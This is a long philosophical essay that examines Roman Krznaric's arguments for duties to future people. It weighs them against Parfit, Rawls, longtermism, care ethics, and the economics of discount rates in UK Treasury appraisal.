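# Roman Krznaric's case for intergenerational justice and the interests of future people

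## What does Krznaric say we owe to future people, and on what grounds?

Intergenerational justice concerns what people living at one time owe, in fairness or by right, to people living at another. Moral philosophers and economists have written a large technical literature on it. Roman Krznaric, an Australian writer who lives in Oxford, has brought the subject to general readers, chiefly with *The Good Ancestor* (2020). The book argues that people alive today owe far more to future people (people not yet born, whoever they turn out to be) than their political and economic institutions allow.

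According to *About Roman*, the biography on his website, Krznaric grew up in Sydney and Hong Kong, took a doctorate in political science and worked on human rights in Guatemala. In *Theodore Zeldin and The Oxford Muse*, Krznaric (2026) recalled giving up on academia after the PhD and some temporary teaching. From 2003 to 2006 he worked for the historian Theodore Zeldin, running a foundation that set up conversations between strangers. He has since written books on empathy, work and history, and he is a senior research fellow at Oxford's Centre for Eudaimonia and Human Flourishing. *The Good Ancestor* describes six ways of thinking long-term. Its fifth chapter is titled "Intergenerational Justice: Reasons to Respect the Seventh Generation", according to the contents list reproduced on the blog sejinlifeforce (2024). Krznaric (2020) gave a short version of the moral argument in *Future generations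 deserve good ancestors. Will you be one?*, published in the magazine *Psyche* in July 2020, the month the book came out in Britain.

Krznaric still makes the case in much the same terms. In a talk, *How Can We Be Good Ancestors?*, Krznaric (2025) argued again that we have colonised the future and use it as a dump for problems we can't or won't solve. He also described handing his ballot in a UK election to his children, because more of their future than his depended on it. His emphasis has shifted, however, and his latest book, *History for Tomorrow* (2024), turns to the past. He told Palomeque (2026), in *Mirar al pasado puede ayudar a orientarnos en este presente turbulento*, that the book grew out of frustration with politicians who think only of the next election and expect technology to fix everything else, and that he wanted to study what past societies had got right. Learning from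 history is a new remedy for the problem he described in 2020, and his grounds for concern are the same.

### Nobody's time

Krznaric begins by arguing that people treat the future as a distant colony with nobody in it, where they can dump ecological damage, technological risk and nuclear waste. He compares this to *terra nullius*, "nobody's land", the legal doctrine under which Britain colonised Australia as though no Indigenous people lived there. He calls the equivalent attitude to the future *tempus nullius*, "nobody's time". He had used the phrase before the book, in *Why we need to reinvent democracy for the long-term* (Krznaric, 2019), an essay for BBC Future that the Nairobi Law Monthly reprinted. There he glossed it as "empty time" and included public debt among the things we dump. Talking to Five Books, he linked the colonial metaphor to Tim Flannery's *The Future Eaters*, in which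 one generation colonises the future by consuming the natural wealth of those to come.

The parallel with Australia is inexact in one respect. *Terra nullius* was a false claim about the present, since people were living on the land and the colonists could see them. Future people don't exist yet. Krznaric is criticizing the inference from this that they never will, or that they won't count when they do. That inference is also mistaken, and probably common, but a government can make it without dispossessing anyone alive now.

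There is also a question about who has done the colonising. *On Intergenerational Justice* (2023), an essay in the *Australian Humanities Review*, argues that a generation is not a single agent. States, political parties, corporations and privileged classes pass a world on, and ordinary citizens do so only in the last instance. Krznaric partly concedes this. The passage of his book quoted by Oxfam's reviewer is addressed especially to people in wealthy nations, and his *Psyche* essay has a similar qualification. But the "we" of his arguments usually means everyone alive, which counts a subsistence farmer among the colonisers along with an oil company.

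Krznaric writes that he spent nearly a decade studying democracy without once noticing that democracies shut out people not yet born "in the same way" as they once shut out slaves and women. Future people have no vote and no purchasing power, so nothing makes a politician or a firm attend to their interests. They are exposed to whatever the living leave behind, and his examples include rising seas, AI-controlled weapons and engineered pandemics.

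Part of this is plainly right. Enslaved people and women had interests that the law affected and that electoral politics could safely ignore, and the same is true of people who will live in 2150. But "in the same way" is too strong. Enslaved people and women without the vote could say what they thought of their situation, and they could march, petition, refuse to work or escape. Once they had the vote, they could use it against representatives who let them down. The unborn can do none of this. No one can ask them what they want, and no one who speaks for them will ever answer to them. Krznaric acknowledges this in *Cultivating Long Term Thinking w/ Roman Krznaric*, where he told the podcaster Luke Robert Mason that future people cannot throw themselves in front of the King's horse like a suffragette or block a bridge in Alabama like a civil rights marcher.

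Krznaric answers that a right does not need a holder who can claim it. He pointed out to Mason that corporations gained rights in the late nineteenth century and that New Zealand has given a river legal personhood. Politicians find it hard to see how an unborn person could have a right, he said, but "You just write it into a law, you just do it." He also cited a 1993 Philippine case in which a lawyer named Oposa sued the government on behalf of 43 children over licences to log old forests and, as Krznaric tells it, won.

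This shows that the law can protect those who cannot speak, as it already does for infants, but it leaves another worry unanswered. Women and enslaved people lacked more than protection. Others made decisions for them, and the remedy was to let them decide for themselves. The unborn cannot do so, and the best anyone can offer them is a guardian. Opponents of women's suffrage also appealed to guardianship, saying that husbands and fathers already spoke for women. Guardians for future people also depend on the goodwill of people alive now. Krznaric's 2019 list of such bodies includes Israel's Ombudsman for Future Generations, a post that existed from 2001 until 2006, when Israel abolished it because it seemed to have too much power to delay legislation. The people it represented could not object. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner under an act of 2015, and Finland has a parliamentary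 Committee for the Future, but these too last only as long as present voters tolerate them.

So the analogy supports a duty to take the interests of future people into account. It gives much less support to the idea that they are an oppressed electorate waiting for the vote. It also does not show why their interests should count for as much as Krznaric thinks. He has three separate arguments for giving them that weight.

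### The Scales, the Arrow and the Baton

Krznaric traces the Scales to utilitarian philosophy. Put everyone now alive on one side of a pair of scales and everyone yet to be born on the other, and the living are heavily outweighed. Written out, the argument needs three premises, of which he states only the second:

1. A person's wellbeing matters equally whenever that person lives.
2. Far more people will live in the future than are alive today.
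3. What people do now affects how well those future people live.

The conclusion is that the interests of future people, added together, outweigh ours. Krznaric puts it as a question, asking how we could possibly "ignore their wellbeing" and think our own so much more valuable. This could mean only that we may not ignore future people, which would hold even if there were just one. It could also mean that their claims outweigh ours, a stronger conclusion that depends heavily on how many of them there will be.

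Krznaric counts 7.8 billion people alive in 2020, about 100 billion who have lived and died over the past 50,000 years, and 6.75 trillion who will be born over the next 50,000. That makes roughly 865 future people for each living one. The 6.75 trillion figure assumes that "this century's birth rate is maintained", which he treats as a constant 135 million births a year. The same rate gives his figure for the next thousand years, a little over 135 billion.

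Births have never held steady for anything like that long, and the total is extremely sensitive to small departures. Suppose births start at 135 million a year and fall by a constant fraction $r$ each year. Then all the births there will ever be come to

$$135 \text{ million} \times \left(1 + (1-r) + (1-r)^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{135 \text{ million}}{r}.$$

With $r$ at 0.1%, the total is 135 billion. The whole of the remaining future would then have only as many births as Krznaric expects in the next millennium, and his figure of 6.75 trillion would be fifty times too high. His estimate assumes no mass extinction or "dramatic fall in the birth rate", but a fall of 0.1% a year isn't dramatic. It would cut annual births by about 8% over an eighty-year lifetime.

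Similar projections give very different answers depending on what they hold fixed. In one Our World in Data scenario, 100 trillion children are born over the next 800,000 years. If world population settled at one billion, the same scenario would yield 9.1 trillion. Swanson and Tayman (2025) extrapolated the current decline in birth rates and found that humans could be extinct by 2394. Their result is no more reliable as a forecast than Krznaric's, since it also extends a present trend for centuries. But "if things go on as they are" can mean either a constant number of births or a constant rate of decline, which lead to entirely different futures.

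The 500-century projection is also in tension with an extinction estimate that Krznaric accepts elsewhere. Andrew Anthony's *Observer* review of the book, which sejinlifeforce reposted, notes that he cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of human extinction in the next century. If that risk recurred every century, the expected number of future births would be only about 75 billion, even with births constant at 135 million a year. Ord's estimate covers only the coming century, so the risk need not recur, but projecting births across 500 centuries requires some assumption about it.

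This weakens the basic comparison less than one might think. Future births outnumber the 7.8 billion people now living as long as $r$ is below about 1.7%, meaning that births halve no more than once every forty years. Even with a gentle permanent decline, there would be about seventeen future people for each person now alive, though not the trillions that would make the living a tiny minority. Anyone who uses the Scales to decide how much we should give up, and not merely that we should give up something, is relying on a number nobody knows.

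The Arrow does not depend on the count at all. Krznaric takes it from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Someone shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a person there. If the archer should have known that somebody might be in the wood, the archer is guilty of gross negligence. It is no excuse that the victim was far away, or that the archer could not have said who it would be. Parfit then makes the same claim about people who are far away in time. The steps are these:

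1. It is wrong to expose people to serious harm through negligence, even if they are distant and we cannot identify them.
2. Distance in time excuses no more than distance in space.
3. Some of what we do now, such as leaving radioactive waste or burning fossil fuels, exposes future people to serious harm.

It follows that doing these things carelessly wrongs those people. Krznaric adds his own example to support the second step. If it is wrong to plant a bomb on a train that would harm a child now, it is equally wrong to plant one with a timer of ten minutes, ten days or ten years. The bomb with the ten-year timer could harm a nine-year-old who had not been born when the bomber set it, and hardly anyone would think that made the bombing more acceptable. The same reasoning applies to high-level nuclear waste, which has a significant chance of harming someone over the centuries or millennia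 it remains dangerous.

This is the most persuasive of his arguments, since readers need only apply a rule they already accept. But it establishes only a duty not to harm future people, not a duty to leave them a library or a hospital. The archer and the bomber also have no good reason for what they do, whereas people who burn fuel to heat a house have one. Negligence normally means taking an *unreasonable* risk, so one has to know what the risk was for and what people would have had to give up to avoid it. Krznaric's own summary, "The fewer arrows we fire, the better", favors reducing risk but leaves out what we would have to give up to do so. Parfit's own non-identity problem raises a further difficulty, because the person in the wood is there whether or not the archer shoots, while large policies change who comes to exist.

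The Baton extends the Golden Rule, "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you", to future generations. We should treat future people as we would want past people to have treated us, and not impose on them any harm or dangerous risk that we would have been unwilling to accept ourselves. Krznaric gives examples of legacies we might wish our forebears had not passed on, such as colonial racism, patriarchal attitudes and an industrial system that runs on hydrocarbons. If we resent inheriting those, he asks, what grounds do we have for passing on ecological damage and technological risk?

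Unlike the Arrow, this argument also covers gifts to future people. Krznaric retells a story from the Talmud in which someone asks a man why he is planting a carob tree that will bear no fruit in his lifetime. The man answers that his ancestors planted for him, and he is planting for his descendants. Public health institutions and great works of art are also gifts that one generation leaves to later ones.

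The difficulty is that we inherit benefits and harms together. The industrial economy that Krznaric would rather not have inherited also paid for much of the medicine and public health he is glad to have. He told Mason that his partner might well have died giving birth to their twins in the era before modern medicine. So the question "would you have wanted your ancestors to do this?" often has no clear answer for coal, and it will have none for many of the things people are doing today. The rule also needs some limit on what a recipient may reasonably want. I might wish that my great-grandparents had lived on bread and saved everything for me, but my wish would not have obliged them to do so. The Baton does give a clear answer about harms that bring no matching benefit to those who inherit them, or that we could have avoided with little sacrifice.

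### The claims of people alive now

Krznaric himself raises the objection that children now at risk of dying from causes related to malnutrition should come first. He puts their number at 150 million, most of them in developing countries. *What We Owe the Future* (2026), a Third Bit blog post, makes the objection more sharply, arguing that roughly 700 million living people lack clean water, secure food or basic medical care, and that talk of obligations to the future can be an excuse for delaying justice to poor communities already harmed by extraction and pollution.

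He replies that the two struggles are compatible. Today's children are "part of our future generations", so money spent on their health and schooling already serves intergenerational justice. Some measures also help present and future people at once. His example is the lawsuit in which the American organisation Our Children's Trust sought a legal right to a clean and healthy atmosphere. A win would have benefited both groups by curbing the fossil fuel industry. This is a fair answer to the charge about pollution, because the families who live beside a refinery today would be the first to gain from its closure.

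The lawsuit failed. Our Children's Trust's *Juliana v. U.S* (2025) recounts that 21 young plaintiffs filed it in August 2015. They argued, according to ABA Journal's *Climate change case that 'ignited a movement' ends*, that the government is a trustee of the environment with a duty to preserve it. In 2020 the federal appeals court in San Francisco dismissed the case, saying the issue belonged with the political branches of government. The plaintiffs rewrote their complaint, but in May 2024 the same court ordered that dismissed too. The obstacle both times was standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show a personal injury the court can put right. On 24 March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, ending the case. Krznaric had told Mason in 2020 that the plaintiffs were "probably going to lose".

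The defeat bears more on Krznaric's advice to write rights into law than on the claim that the interests of present and future people can overlap, which it doesn't refute. These plaintiffs were alive, had lawyers and could describe their injuries, yet they still could not get a trial. Related cases in the states went better. Justia's *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Appeal in Climate Change Lawsuit* reports that Montana's supreme court recognised a right to a safe and livable climate, and that Hawaii settled a suit by agreeing to decarbonise its transport system by 2045. Montana's constitution already contained an explicit environmental guarantee, which the federal Constitution lacks. This gives Krznaric some support, because writing a right into law before a case begins seems to help.

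His reply does fail when present and future people compete for a single budget. Suppose a government can pay either for a feeding programme this year or for a safer nuclear waste store that will prevent a leak in the year 3000. The store does nothing for a child who dies of malnutrition this winter. The feeding programme may do some good for later generations, since healthy children grow up to raise healthier children, but it won't stop the leak. Calling today's children "future generations" makes spending on them count as spending on the future, but it doesn't protect the people of the year 3000 from the leak.

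His three arguments either do not settle the choice between the clinic and the waste store, or settle it in a way he would dislike. With 865 future people for every living one, the Scales, taken at face value, could favour the future in almost any contest where the benefits reached enough future people, and the 150 million children would have to wait. The Arrow also favours the waste store if a duty not to harm is stricter than a duty to help. Krznaric clearly doesn't want the children to wait. He acknowledges the question, asking whether today's generation should give up "a little or a lot" for its successors. He then turns to discounting, the economists' practice of giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it falls, and rejects it. He recommends living within the planet's ecological limits instead. That would cap the damage the living may do, but a finance minister would still not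 know how to divide the money between the clinic and the waste store.

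## How does his case compare with the work of moral philosophers?

Moral philosophers have worked on arguments closely related to Krznaric's three for about half a century, mostly with less confidence than he has. He takes the Arrow, his argument from harm at a distance, from a chapter of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. In the same chapter, Parfit describes a problem that the example of the archer cannot resolve.

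### The Arrow and the non-identity problem

Imagine a community that must choose between depleting a natural resource and conserving it. If it depletes the resource, life will be slightly better for the next few generations and then much worse for centuries. Most people would say that depletion harms those who live in the later centuries. Parfit's argument that it harms none of them runs as follows:

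1. Who comes into existence depends on which egg and which sperm meet. If a couple conceive a month later, they have a different child.
2. A choice between depletion and conservation changes where people live, what work they do, whom they meet and when they have children. After enough generations, nobody alive under depletion would have existed under conservation.
3. People in the depleted world have worse lives than other people would have had under conservation, but their lives are still worth living.
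4. An act harms someone only if it makes that person worse off than he or she would otherwise have been.
5. Without depletion, the people in the depleted world would not have been better off, because they would never have existed. So depletion harms none of them.

Even small changes in people's lives can change who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites a European Commission finding that Erasmus, the European student exchange scheme, may have led to more than a million babies. Most of them would probably not exist if neither parent had taken part. A century-long energy policy would have a far larger effect on who exists. The Oxford philosopher Thomas Sinclair (2020), in *Why should we care if humans die out?*, applies the argument to climate change. He argues that avoiding catastrophe would require such large changes in how people live that, if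 we fail to make them, the people who inherit the damaged planet will owe their existence to our negligence.

A defender of depletion can argue that it made nobody worse off, and so doesn't need to appeal to distance in time. That argument doesn't excuse the archer, because his victim would otherwise have walked home unhurt.

Krznaric's essay in *Psyche* quotes the arrow passage but never mentions this difficulty. The writer Derek Sivers doesn't mention it either in his long notes on *The Good Ancestor*. Those notes are one reader's selections, so the book may still discuss it, but the Arrow as Krznaric states it assumes that the people we hurt would have existed anyway.

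Parfit still thought depletion was wrong, but he concluded that harm to particular people can't be the whole explanation. He proposed that we have a duty to bring about the better outcome, whoever exists in it. He supported this with a choice between two medical programmes, with money for only one. In the first, doctors test pregnant women and treat fetuses that have a certain condition. In the second, they test women before conception and advise carriers to wait two months and take a harmless treatment, after which they will conceive a different child without the condition. Each programme would prevent the same number of cases. Cancelling the pregnancy tests would be worse for particular children, while cancelling the tests before conception would be worse for no one, since the children born with the condition would not otherwise have existed. Parfit thought the programmes equally worth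 funding and called this the No-Difference View.

Sinclair objects that duties to do good are weak. Most people go far out of their way not to kill anyone, while very many don't give to charities that save lives. The No-Difference View partly answers this, because it makes our reason to help equally strong whether or not our choice changes who exists. But both of Parfit's programmes help people, whereas the Arrow is persuasive because it involves wounding someone. A person could value the two programmes equally and still think it much worse to wound a stranger than to leave a stranger without help.

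Other philosophers, including Lukas Meyer and Seana Shiffrin, keep the idea of harm and reject step 4. They hold that we can also harm people by causing them to live below a decent minimum, even if they could not have existed in any better state. This avoids comparing someone's life with never having existed. Parfit doubted that appealing to rights could help, because a right against depletion would in effect be a right not to be born. Defenders of the minimum reply that people can be glad to exist and still legitimately complain about being worse off than they ought to be.

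If a minimum is the only test of harm, it misses some obvious harms. A thief who steals a rich man's convertible harms him without bringing him close to poverty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore discusses a combined test, on which an act can harm people either by making them worse off or by leaving them below the minimum. This test counts the theft as a harm, but it still implies that depletion harms no one if later people are comfortable, even if different people would have existed without depletion and been rich. Parfit would object to depletion even in that case.

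Krznaric's own examples come out differently under these answers:

- **The bomb on the train** raises no difficulty. A hidden bomb does almost nothing to change who gets born, so the nine-year-old would have been there anyway, and setting it is wrong on every view.
- **Nuclear waste** is harder than he makes it look. Parfit himself used buried waste to illustrate the non-identity problem. In his example a community chooses a risky energy policy, and centuries later an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people who would not have existed under a safer one. The decent-minimum view can still say that the policy harms them, at least if dying early of radiation counts as falling below the minimum. Parfit's duty condemns the policy only if its overall results are worse than those of the alternatives.
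- **Burning fossil fuels** harms, on the decent-minimum view, those whom heat, flood or hunger pushes below the line. It does not harm people who are merely poorer than others would have been. Parfit's duty takes both groups into account, but it also takes into account whatever good the fuel did.

So the Arrow still holds, but in most of the cases Krznaric cares about, it depends on either a minimum or a comparison of outcomes. I think the minimum suits him better because it keeps his idea that we wrong particular people.

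### The Baton and just savings

The Baton, Krznaric's version of the Golden Rule for generations, closely resembles the just savings principle of John Rawls, the American political philosopher. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked how much each generation should save for the next, counting knowledge, skills and institutions as savings along with machines. Under the later form of his principle, each generation should follow the rule that it would want all earlier generations to have followed. The people who choose the rule know that they belong to the same generation, but not which one.

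That last condition addresses a weakness in the Golden Rule, because anyone tempted to demand boundless sacrifice from earlier generations might belong to one of them. Krznaric seems to have seen the appeal of this. Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of The Good Ancestor* describes a further argument in the book, the Blindfold, which he leaves out of the *Psyche* essay. In it, you decide how to distribute resources without knowing your social position or the generation you would be born into. Sivers also records a "veil of ignorance", Rawls's name for this device.

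Rawls adds that each generation must save for later ones only until just institutions are secure, at a rate that depends on how far the society has progressed. After that, justice no longer requires people to make their successors richer. They must still maintain the institutions, and Rawls also thought they should leave at least the equivalent of what they received.

Rawls had some trouble explaining why anyone behind the veil of ignorance would agree to save for later generations. Earlier generations have either saved or not, and no agreement made now can change that, so selfish people might keep everything. In 1971 he assumed that people care about their descendants. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he dropped that assumption and instead required people to choose a rule that they would want every earlier generation to have followed.

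The Baton has no stopping point, and it does not specify how much each generation should pass on. Ruth Makoff and Rupert Read (2016), in *Beyond Just Justice*, quote the economist Robert Solow's suggestion that our ancestors, who were much poorer than we are, were "probably excessively generous" to us, and could fairly have saved a little less and enjoyed a little more. As recipients, we would hardly have asked them to save less. As givers, we might well feel that a poor generation should not go without to enrich a wealthier one. The Golden Rule lets us consider the question from both positions but gives us no way to combine the answers.

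The Baton deals with climate damage better than some academic theories do. According to the political theorist Edward Page, whom Makoff and Read criticise, we repay our predecessors by handing on benefits like those they gave us, and have no such duty to pass on what we never received. On this view, if earlier generations have already damaged the climate, we have received less and so owe less. Krznaric instead asks what we would have *wanted* to receive, so inheriting a damaged climate gives us a reason to stop the damage.

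Rawls's stopping point is also lower than Krznaric would like. A country could keep its courts and elections in good order while it lost its forests. According to an article in Prospect, Parfit and others thought that securing a minimum for future people is not enough. But a duty to benefit future people whenever they would gain could be far too demanding, because there may be so many of them. Krznaric's carob tree and great works of art are gifts that go beyond what Rawls thought justice requires. One way to defend such gifts is to say that we owe respect to the valuable things our predecessors left us, and so should not wilfully destroy them. On that account, future people benefit from the duty, but we owe it to people of the past and present.

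### The Scales and the number of future people

Krznaric's Scales argument is ambiguous because the number of future people depends partly on what the living decide. It could mean that people who are going to exist matter as much as we do, or that we have a reason to bring more people into existence, because every good life adds weight to the scale.

Many people accept that future lives matter but deny that we have a reason to create more of them. On this view, a couple who know that their child would have a miserable life have a reason not to conceive, but a couple who know that their child would be happy have no duty to conceive for the child's sake. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry and have argued about how to justify it since Jan Narveson's 1967 paper "Utilitarianism and New Generations".

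A utilitarian who simply adds up wellbeing has to reject the asymmetry, and also faces what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Suppose ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 100, for a total of one trillion. In another world, two trillion people each have a wellbeing of 1, so their lives are barely worth living. This utilitarian has to rank the second world higher because its total is two trillion.

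Krznaric probably doesn't mean to go that far. He treats the number of future people as a forecast, not a target, and his essay doesn't urge anyone to have more children. The repugnant conclusion is therefore not an objection to his case.

But this modest reading makes it hard to explain why extinction would be so bad. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. As The New York Review of Books recounts, he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing the last one percent would destroy the entire human future. If we owe consideration only to people who will exist, then after the second war there are no future people whose interests we failed to consider. That war would still be a monstrous crime against everyone alive, but the modest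 reading does not explain the further loss Parfit described. Krznaric needs to explain this loss, since he often describes the long-term survival of our species as a goal.

### Longtermism and one-planet thriving

The philosophers Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill and Toby Ord are among the best-known defenders of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Like Krznaric, they start from the premise that future people matter and may vastly outnumber us. Greaves and MacAskill defend a strong version of the view. *A case against strong longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises it as the claim that the best option is whatever makes the long-term future go well, because the expected long-term effects far outweigh any short-term ones.

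The calculation behind this multiplies a probability by a number of lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that more than $10^{54}$ people could live in the future. Suppose that some project lowers the chance of losing that future by only one part in $10^{40}$. The expected gain is

$$10^{54} \times 10^{-40} = 10^{14} \text{ lives},$$

or a hundred trillion, which no feeding programme could match. Greaves and MacAskill argue that their conclusion does not depend on wanting more people, since we might also improve the lives of whoever exists later. But many longtermists do want a larger future. In his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill writes that if future people will be sufficiently well off, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good.

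Krznaric starts from similar numbers but reaches a very different goal. He told Mason that humanity needs a single guiding aim, which he calls "one planet thriving". BJGP Life's *Book review* explains this as a world that can meet the needs of future generations from the resources of a finite planet. This aim would not satisfy anyone who ranks futures by the number of good lives in them. If births continued at Krznaric's rate of 135 million a year for a billion years, roughly as long as Earth may stay habitable, about $1.35 \times 10^{17}$ people would be born. That is a tiny fraction of Bostrom's figure, which depends on people, or minds of some kind, spreading far beyond Earth.

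He distrusts the technologies that such a future would require. In the interview he separates three hopes:

- **Techno-escape** is the plan to settle other planets. Krznaric compares it to climbing a mountain before putting the base camp in order. His notes of caution in the book include the point that nowhere else in the solar system is as hospitable as the Antarctic or the top of Everest.
- **Techno-split** is the transhumanist hope of becoming a new kind of human. He expects some enhancement whatever anyone does, but fears that the wealthy will get it first and treat everyone else as inferior.
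- **Techno-fix** is the belief that technology will let us carry on as we are. His example is geoengineering, where a failed experiment might stop the Asian monsoon. He doubts that we have any right to impose such risks on future generations.

Krznaric objects mainly to settling space too early. He told Mason that once people have learned to live within Earth's limits, they can terraform Mars as much as they like. Ord also wants humanity to make itself safe before it attempts anything grander, so the two may disagree less about what to do in the next century than about why. Krznaric thinks we should protect a living planet whose inhabitants flourish generation after generation, whereas many longtermists value safety largely because of how much could come afterwards.

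When Krznaric complained to Mason of "a very narrow form of long-termism", he was talking about Gus Levy, a former head of Goldman Sachs who had described the bank as greedy for the long term, and not about these philosophers. Elsewhere in the conversation he uses "long-termism" approvingly, for long-term thinking in general. An essay from the University of Copenhagen likewise distinguishes calls to reinvent democracy for the long term, the theme of his 2019 essay for the BBC, from longtermism as an ideology linked to philanthropy. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, published on Rupert Read's website, is hostile to longtermism and dismisses its vision of the future as fanciful.

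### What we have at stake, and what care requires

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account of why extinction would be so bad doesn't require adding up future lives. He argues that much of what we value depends on other people coming after us. Medical researchers may work towards cures that will arrive only after they die. Scholars, athletes and religious believers take part in traditions that began before them and that they expect to continue. If we learned that humanity was about to end, many of these activities would lose much of their point. Sinclair concludes from this that environmental activists should show people how much they themselves have to lose.

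Scheffler's account avoids the non-identity problem, because the interests at stake belong to people who already exist. It also fits an example Krznaric gave Mason, the Future Library in Oslo, where writers deposit books that no one will read until 2114 and so plainly need future readers. But our projects don't depend on everyone in the future faring well. If buried waste leaks in ten thousand years and poisons one village, philosophy, football and medical research will carry on, so the account gives us little reason to build a better container. We still need something like the Arrow to justify building one.

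Makoff and Read go further and question whether justice is the right idea at all. They argue that distributive justice treats present and future people as two groups dividing up a stock of goods, when the later group grows out of the earlier one. Their example is a rosemary bush with five sprigs in its first year. If we take all five this year and plan to take five next year, the shares are equal, but the plant will probably die. If we take one now, we may be able to take at least five next year without hurting it. Thinking about fair shares distracts us from the health of the bush, which is what matters.

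Makoff and Read are also sceptical of fair procedures, because people a century from now cannot hold us to account. We create the conditions those people will live in, much as parents do for a baby, and we would be appalled by a parent who treated a baby merely "fairly". Makoff and Read therefore want care to come first, with justice in a smaller role. They see the non-identity problem as a sign that philosophers have misapplied a notion of harm drawn from dealings between living people. They think we should ask instead what kinds of lives and circumstances we are helping to bring about, whoever will live in them.

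That question is a good one, but it is very close to Parfit's, who also thought we should compare the futures we might create without asking who would exist in them. Makoff and Read add a motive, which matches Krznaric's remedies better than his talk of justice does. Krznaric borrows the biologist Janine Benyus's idea that other species last because they take care of the place that will take care of their offspring, which sounds much more like tending a rosemary bush than dividing a harvest.

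We cannot work out from care alone how far to favour the future, though. Michael Slote, another defender of care ethics, thinks it supports stronger obligations to people close to us in time. Makoff and Read disagree, saying that future people should sometimes come first. Both sides appeal to care, so we need some other reason to choose between them. A parent who loves two sick children equally but has enough medicine for only one faces the same difficulty.

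## Is he right to reject discounting?

Economists use discounting to weigh benefits to people who live at different times, and Krznaric thinks it is unjust. In his *Psyche* essay, he compares it to perspective, because discounting gives people's interests less weight the further in the future they live, just as people look smaller the further away they stand. He argues that this leads governments to turn down long-term projects, because benefits more than about 50 years away become negligible. He calls discounting almost a pure expression of the colonisation of the future, an attitude he names *tempus nullius*.

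His objection is sound against one component of the discount rate, but that component is usually small. A larger one comes from the expectation that later people will be richer, and his reply to that works only for things that money can't replace.

### What happens to a benefit after 50 years

Krznaric described discounting to Mason as a bit like compound interest in reverse. At 3.5% a year, £100 grows to £103.50, so a benefit of £103.50 next year has a present value of £100. A benefit $B$ that arrives in $t$ years has a present value of

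$$PV = \frac{B}{(1+r)^t},$$

where $r$ is the annual discount rate. Analysts take out inflation first, so this is not a correction for rising prices. For a benefit of £1 million, the present values are:

| Annual rate | In 50 years | In 100 years | In 175 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4% | £499,000 | £249,000 | £88,000 |
| 3.5% | £179,000 | £32,000 | £2,430 |
| 6% | £54,000 | £2,950 | £37 |

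The economist Nicholas Stern used a discount rate of 1.4% in his 2006 review of climate change for the UK government. The UK Treasury's main rate was 3.5% until October 2026, and the American economist William Nordhaus has used rates as high as 6%. The last column covers 175 years, or seven generations of 25 years each. Moving from 3.5% to Stern's rate makes a benefit 50 years away nearly three times as valuable today, and a benefit 175 years away 36 times as valuable.

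At a 3.5% discount rate, a benefit 50 years away loses 82% of its value, but the remaining 18% isn't negligible. Krznaric's case is stronger when we count everything after year 50 together. If a project pays the same amount every year forever, all the payments after year 50 make up 18% of its present value. They count for less than a quarter as much as the payments of the first 50 years, however many generations they reach.

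HM Treasury's real schedule gives the distant future more weight than a flat 3.5% rate would. Its February 2026 guidance, *Discounting*, set the rate at 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125. At those rates, a benefit of £1 million would be worth about £197,000 today if it arrived in 50 years and £51,000 if it arrived in 100.

The rate falls because nobody knows the right rate for the distant future. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. £1 million received in a century is worth about £370,000 today at the first rate and £7,600 at the second, for an average of £189,000. A single rate of about 1.7% gives the same answer, well below the 3% midpoint, because the 5% case adds almost nothing to the average.

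In October 2026 the government cut the main rate to 3%, following a review by two economists. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) had recommended 3% for the first 30 years, then 2.5% to year 75 and 2.25% to year 125. On that schedule the £1 million would be worth £251,000 at 50 years and £78,000 at 100. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

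Krznaric cites a new public hospital as one example of a project that discounting puts at risk. But under the February guidance, analysts discounted effects on health and life at only 1.5%, on the grounds that an extra year of life is worth no less to someone richer. At that rate, a health benefit 50 years away kept almost half its value.

Krznaric has more reason to dislike another HM Treasury rule, which since 2018 has limited present-value calculations to 125 years. The main calculation therefore gives no weight to people 175 years away, whereas discounting alone would give them a small weight.

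### Two reasons for discounting

Krznaric calls Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and economist, the inventor of discounting. Many economists do trace their approach to Ramsey's 1928 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, though the formula they now call the Ramsey rule doesn't appear in it, as Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, point out. The rule is

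$$r = \delta + \eta g.$$

Here $r$ is the discount rate for consumption, roughly the goods and services people use. Pure time preference, $\delta$, is the rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. Consumption per person grows at the rate $g$. The parameter $\eta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If $\eta$ is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if $\eta$ is 2, it does a quarter as much.

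The Treasury's old 3.5% discount rate was the sum of 0.5% for $\delta$, 2% for growth (with $\eta$ at 1), and 1% for catastrophes and other risks that analysts don't normally include in an appraisal.

Krznaric quotes Ramsey's remark that discounting is "ethically indefensible" and comes from weakness of the imagination. Ramsey was talking about discounting later *enjoyments*, which is $\delta$, so his remark doesn't apply to the other 3 percentage points of the Treasury's rate. HM Treasury also cited Stern's ethical objection and told analysts to repeat the calculation without $\delta$ for projects longer than 50 years. Leaving out $\delta$ raised the present value of £1 million 50 years away from £197,000 to £248,000.

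Over longer periods, though, $\delta$ matters a great deal. At 1% a year, with no growth and no risk, the welfare of someone living 175 years from now has about 17.5% of the weight of ours, even though their pain would hurt just as much. Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen, in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), asked readers to imagine learning at 21 that they must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. If Cleopatra had discounted welfare at 1% a year, a death today would have had roughly one seven-hundred-millionth the weight of a death in her own time.

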